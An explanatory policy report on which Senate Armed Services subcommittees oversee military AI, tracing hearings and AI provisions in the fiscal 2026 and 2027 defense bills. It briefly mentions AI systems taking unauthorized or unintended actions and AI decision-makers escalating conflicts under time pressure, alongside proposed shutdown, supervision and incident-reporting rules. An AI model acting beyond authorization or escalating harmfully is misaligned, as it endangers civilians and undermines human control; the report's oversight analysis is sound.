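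Elissa Slotkin was most concerned about competition with China, which she understood to be 6 to 12 months behind the United States. She challenged the decision to sell China advanced Nvidia chips. Michael replied that the sales might slow China's own chip industry and keep its programmers dependent on American technology, though he called this a theory still under debate. He added that the sales under discussion totaled fewer chips than the 250,000 in the largest US data center. Slotkin, who had introduced a bill on military AI safeguards, argued that Congress should set the limits on the technology, as it had for nuclear weapons.

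At these two hearings, Emerging Threats dealt mainly with AI research and weapons, while Cybersecurity dealt mainly with software, data and cyber operations. But Rounds spent much of his time at the Cybersecurity hearing on autonomous weapons, and cyberattacks came up at the Emerging Threats hearing. Michael called Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the "first cyber weapon" of its kind and expected OpenAI and Google to produce their own versions by the end of 2026.

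The choice of witnesses mattered more. Ernst and Slotkin could ask the officials about specific requests and policies. Rounds and Rosen heard a wider range of ideas, but from witnesses who could not commit the Pentagon to anything.

### Do hearings follow the officials in charge?

AI hearings may be spread across subcommittees because each one calls the officials it oversees. The evidence for this is strongest for 2026.

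In March 2019 the Emerging Threats subcommittee heard from Shanahan, the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The deputy secretary of defense had told the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to establish the center in June 2018. The Senate Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction statement from December 2018 did not assign the chief information officer to any subcommittee, so the subject of the hearing probably mattered more than Shanahan's place in the hierarchy. Emerging Threats already oversaw DARPA and the under secretary for research and engineering, and Shanahan described his center's work as a complement to their longer-term research.

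The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later succeeded the center. Michael told Emerging Threats in May 2026 that the Pentagon had consolidated the AI office, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, under his leadership. Emerging Threats oversees his position, so it now has a stronger claim than the Cybersecurity subcommittee to oversee the AI office. Cybersecurity would have the stronger claim if the office were still under the chief information officer, whom the Senate Armed Services Committee has since assigned to that subcommittee.

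The subcommittees' 2026 hearings fit this division. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, testified to the Cybersecurity subcommittee in March about networks, cloud computing and software security, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026). Michael testified to the Emerging Threats subcommittee. Both faced questions about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Davies had signed the order to remove the company's products, and Michael had arranged agreements with other suppliers.

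The reporting lines don't easily explain the closed session in March 2025, because Cybersecurity heard from DARPA, which Emerging Threats oversees. Rounds may have wanted the agency's expertise on cyber tools. The reporting lines also can't explain the open hearings in 2023 and 2025, because no serving Pentagon officials testified at them.

The full committee can also hold hearings itself, regardless of how subjects are divided among its subcommittees. In March 2026 it heard from Major General Steven Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To receive testimony on the American small drone industrial base*, 2026). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether the military was using AI in targeting decisions in Iran and how much humans were involved before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled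 Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*.

The full committee also heard from Special Operations Command and Cyber Command together that April, although different subcommittees oversee them (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Two days later it held a hearing on the defense budget request (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026). Hegseth said of AI at that hearing, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, ABC News, 2026).

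Public hearings are also an incomplete record of oversight. Slotkin mentioned an earlier classified briefing on the AI race with China, and Rounds planned to continue the March 2026 hearing behind closed doors. A Senate Armed Services Committee staff list names a separate lead for each subcommittee, and much of their work never appears in a transcript. Hearings are good evidence of what senators care about and whom they consult, but holding one does not give a subcommittee legal authority over the subject.

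### Senators who sit on both subcommittees

Rounds and Rosen lead the Cybersecurity subcommittee, according to POPVOX. The official member list in the March 2025 hearing record includes Ernst and Slotkin, who lead Emerging Threats, along with Tom Cotton, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt, Kirsten Gillibrand and Gary Peters. Some unofficial lists put all nine Cybersecurity members on Emerging Threats too, but the hearing records do not confirm this. Peters did take part in the Emerging Threats hearing in May 2026.

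In 2019 the subcommittees had nine members each and shared only two, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, neither of whom led a subcommittee, according to the Emerging Threats hearing record and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees of the Committee on Armed Services* (2021). Coordination should be easier now because the leaders of Emerging Threats can question Cybersecurity's witnesses themselves, though neither Ernst nor Slotkin attended the open session in March 2025.

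Ernst announced in 2025 that she would not run for re-election, so Emerging Threats will need a new leader when the next Congress opens in January 2027.

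## Where AI provisions sit in the annual defense bill

Most of the AI provisions in the defense bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 are in the part on cyber matters. The part on research, which the Emerging Threats subcommittee oversees, has few or none. This suggests that the Cybersecurity subcommittee handles much of the AI legislation. But the most important AI text in the 2027 bill, a set of rules for autonomous weapons, came mostly from Jack Reed, the full committee's ranking member.

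### From subcommittee to full committee

Markup starts in the subcommittees. Each one drafts provisions and recommends funding for the programs it oversees, then amends its draft and votes on it. The full committee combines the drafts with text from its own leaders, considers more amendments and votes on the whole bill. The chairman then reports it to the Senate as an "original bill," meaning the committee wrote it instead of amending a bill a senator had already introduced.

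An AI provision can enter the bill in several ways. A subcommittee can write it, a senator can offer it as an amendment in the full committee, or the chairman and ranking member can agree to include it before the members meet. Senators can add more provisions on the floor, and negotiators can add others when they reconcile the bill with the House version. The printed bill does not show how each section was added.

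In 1999 the committee's press release described what each subcommittee had contributed. The committee's recent executive summaries are less helpful for identifying those contributions because most of their headings are regions or subjects, such as "Indo-Pacific" and "Munitions." One heading, "Emerging Threats and Capabilities," shares its name with a subcommittee, and a cyber heading directly follows it in each summary. The table compares the AI items under these two headings.

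| Summary | Under Emerging Threats | Under the cyber heading |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's fiscal 2026 bill | None | Security framework, test environments, team to assess models, AI tools for Cyber Command |
| Final fiscal 2026 Act | None | Security framework, test environments, team to assess models, steering committee on future AI |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill | Two briefings: detecting biological threats, and the Pentagon's wider use of AI | Rules for autonomous weapons and AI, system for deploying AI agents, security standards for agents, study of AI's effect on military skills |

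The headings match the subcommittees' responsibilities fairly well. However, the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the final 2026 Act lists under Emerging Threats a report on quantum-resistant cryptography, which would fit more naturally under Cybersecurity, and the choice of senior officials for moving supplies under attack, which would fit more naturally under Readiness. The headings are a rough guide to which subcommittee handled a subject and don't establish who wrote a provision.

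### The fiscal 2026 Act

AI provisions were not always in the cyber title of the defense bill. The defense act for fiscal 2019 put its main AI provision, section 238, in the title on research. A title on general matters created the AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. By fiscal 2024, the cyber title included several AI provisions, including a program to pay people for finding flaws in AI models. The research title still included a requirement to tell Congress about changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

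The cyber title of the 2026 Act has a subtitle on AI. The title's AI provisions include section 1512 on AI security policy, section 1534 on test environments and section 1535 on a steering committee. The test environments, or "sandboxes," are separate systems in which Pentagon staff can learn to use AI and try out applications. The steering committee is supposed to study where AI is heading and plan how the Pentagon should adopt it.

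Much of this came from the Senate. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 26 to 1 for its version in July 2025, and its summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, listed the sandbox task force, a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, and a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team's jobs included writing a standard assessment method and tracking each model's origins. The steering committee was not in the summary, so it may have come from the House or from the negotiations, although the summary could have omitted it.

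The negotiators also seem to have added AI to a provision on military housing allowances. The Senate committee had wanted the Pentagon to publish how it calculates the allowances and to try a new method based on rents for homes of different sizes. The final Act also called for a study and for better methods that use machine learning and AI. The provision was listed with military personnel policy, so AI can appear in a bill without going through either of the subcommittees that hold most of the AI hearings.

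The committee called the relevant heading "Cybersecurity" in its July summary and "Cybersecurity, Data, & Artificial Intelligence" in its summary of the final Act. It kept the longer heading for 2027.

### How the fiscal 2027 bill arranges AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its markup of the 2027 bill on June 10, 2026, and approved the bill 18 to 9, according to its *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Roger Wicker reported it to the Senate on June 15 as S. 4784.

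The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists 16 section headings that mention artificial intelligence. Fifteen are among the cyber provisions, between sections 1634 and 1655. The other, section 1248, is in the part on foreign countries and would require a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military power.

No heading in the research part, sections 201 to 234, mentions AI. Subjects in that part include quantum computing, "cognitive warfare" and DARPA's hiring of experts. Two other sections there would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office now oversees the Pentagon's AI work.

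The AI provisions extend well beyond computer security to competition among AI suppliers, forecasts of demand for AI, and the choice of models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Among them is Section 1654, which would set biosecurity requirements for buying some AI models, even though Emerging Threats is the subcommittee responsible for biological defense. The committee appears to treat AI as a single subject and to keep it with cyber and data.

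This is reasonably good evidence that the Cybersecurity subcommittee handles much of the AI work, but section headings give little information about funding. The research budget is in funding tables at the back of the bill, where DARPA's AI programs would not need their own sections. Emerging Threats could therefore have a large influence on AI research that doesn't appear in the table of contents.

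The layout of a final Act also depends partly on negotiations with the House, whose Armed Services Committee created a single subcommittee for cyber and AI. Those negotiations can't directly explain the layout of S. 4784, which the Senate committee arranged before any talks on the bill. The staff may have just followed the layout of the previous Act.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

A provision's place in the bill does not prove who wrote it, and the autonomous weapons rules are the clearest example. They are in the cyber part of the bill, apparently in sections 1647 and 1653. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traced most of the language to a bill by Reed and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee. They introduced it on June 8, two days before the markup ended, and the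 Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's working draft.

The rules would require military personnel to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons and AI. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The first phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which did not clearly define it. The committee tried to give it more content by requiring that:

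- human operators can supervise a system, and receive enough data to monitor it;
- they can intervene or shut it down, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates within international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The bill would also write into law the Pentagon's existing process for reviewing autonomous weapons. The department's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A central repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, so that a problem in one program could serve as a warning to others.

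The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would essentially ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment, as well as the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

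That article's title refers to a dispute that became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that one federal judge called the Pentagon's action retaliation. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September.

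The proposed robotics command is in another part of the bill, which covers the Pentagon's organization. Section 917 would establish a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command," responsible for joint training, doctrine and the use of these systems in operations. A four-star general would lead it, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Accounts differ on whether the bill would require the command or only allow it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary uses the word "permitting," but the Arms Control Association described the command as a mandate, and Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the bill would create it.

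### The rival bills

Like Reed and Coons, fellow Democrat Mark Kelly had a proposal. On June 4, he introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. He worked on the bill with Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat from Virginia.

The committee used substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, according to the Arms Control Association. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) credited Kelly with adding the provision on human authority over lethal force. That provision is most likely in Section 1653, on "human oversight of use of force."

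A U.S. Senate bill (2026) on Coons's website, apparently the Coons–Reed bill, would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons and AI systems by how much human judgment each one needs to limit the risk to Pentagon personnel and civilians. The Pentagon could then apply stricter controls to riskier systems, much as Emil Michael had suggested in May. Operators would also need a way to deactivate any system that behaved illegally or in unintended ways.

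A June 2 bill from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would have banned using AI to choose nuclear targets as well as to decide on a launch. The committee left out the targeting ban. Without it, a person could make the final decision to launch while relying on an AI system's choice of target. Another bill from Gillibrand's office lists AI incidents to be reported to the Pentagon, including unauthorized actions by an AI system (U.S. Senate bill text, 2026).

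Elissa Slotkin, the ranking member of the Emerging Threats subcommittee, and Adam Schiff of California had separate bills. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

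For the AI rules, the committee relied mostly on the bill by Reed, its ranking member. Slotkin's bill would have been an obvious starting point if the rules had been mainly a subcommittee project. Reed had more power to bargain with Wicker over the draft, and this may have mattered more than which subcommittee had jurisdiction.

### Are the rules too weak or too slow?

Critics of the Pentagon's approach think phrases such as "appropriate human judgment" leave too much open to interpretation. By mid-June President Trump had updated Directive 3000.09, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that his memorandum called for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would provide it. Tsotniashvili, an expert it quoted, said, "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." Ruben Gallego, by then a senator, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that the update would increase the risk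 to civilians.

Those complaints were about the directive, but the committee's bill uses the same central phrase. The bill also depends on an operational testing office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. After a cut that large, the office might have trouble testing every new system against a realistic enemy.

Supporters can answer that the bill adds verifiable requirements, such as a way to shut a system down and a record of how it chose its targets. Rocco, writing for an advocacy group in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the model reviews, privacy assessments and incident repository. The update to the directive is also a reason to pass a law, because a president can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a statute. The bill is probably better than the directive alone, though much would depend on how the Pentagon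 interpreted "appropriate" and whether it funded the testing.

The opposite worry is that such rules will slow the military down. Defense officials want AI to speed up decisions in a conflict, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Requirements for testing, records and human supervision take time, and an enemy might not follow them.

The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, proposed a command for robotic warfare and called for AI agents "at scale and speed." The bill does not seem to require a person to approve every shot, so automatic ship defenses could remain legal. Speed also carries risks, and Vincent mentioned research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate quickly under time pressure.

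### A stalled bill and a new proposal in October

S. 4784 appears to be still pending in December 2026, and the two obstacles it has faced have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked it in mid-July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, as Chantelle Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also arranged to attach the House version to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate.

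Outside groups were still trying to influence the bill in the fall. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both Armed Services committees. Later that month the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust AI protections in the final Act. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the policy bill as S. 4784, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet produced a final version.

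In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a separate bill on commercial frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and other national security incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

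Banks emphasized insider threats and technology theft, while Gillibrand was more concerned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Their proposal closely resembles the heading of section 1634 in S. 4784, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors." The committee had probably approved a version of the proposal in June, and a separate bill would give the senators another way to pass it if the defense bill remained stalled.
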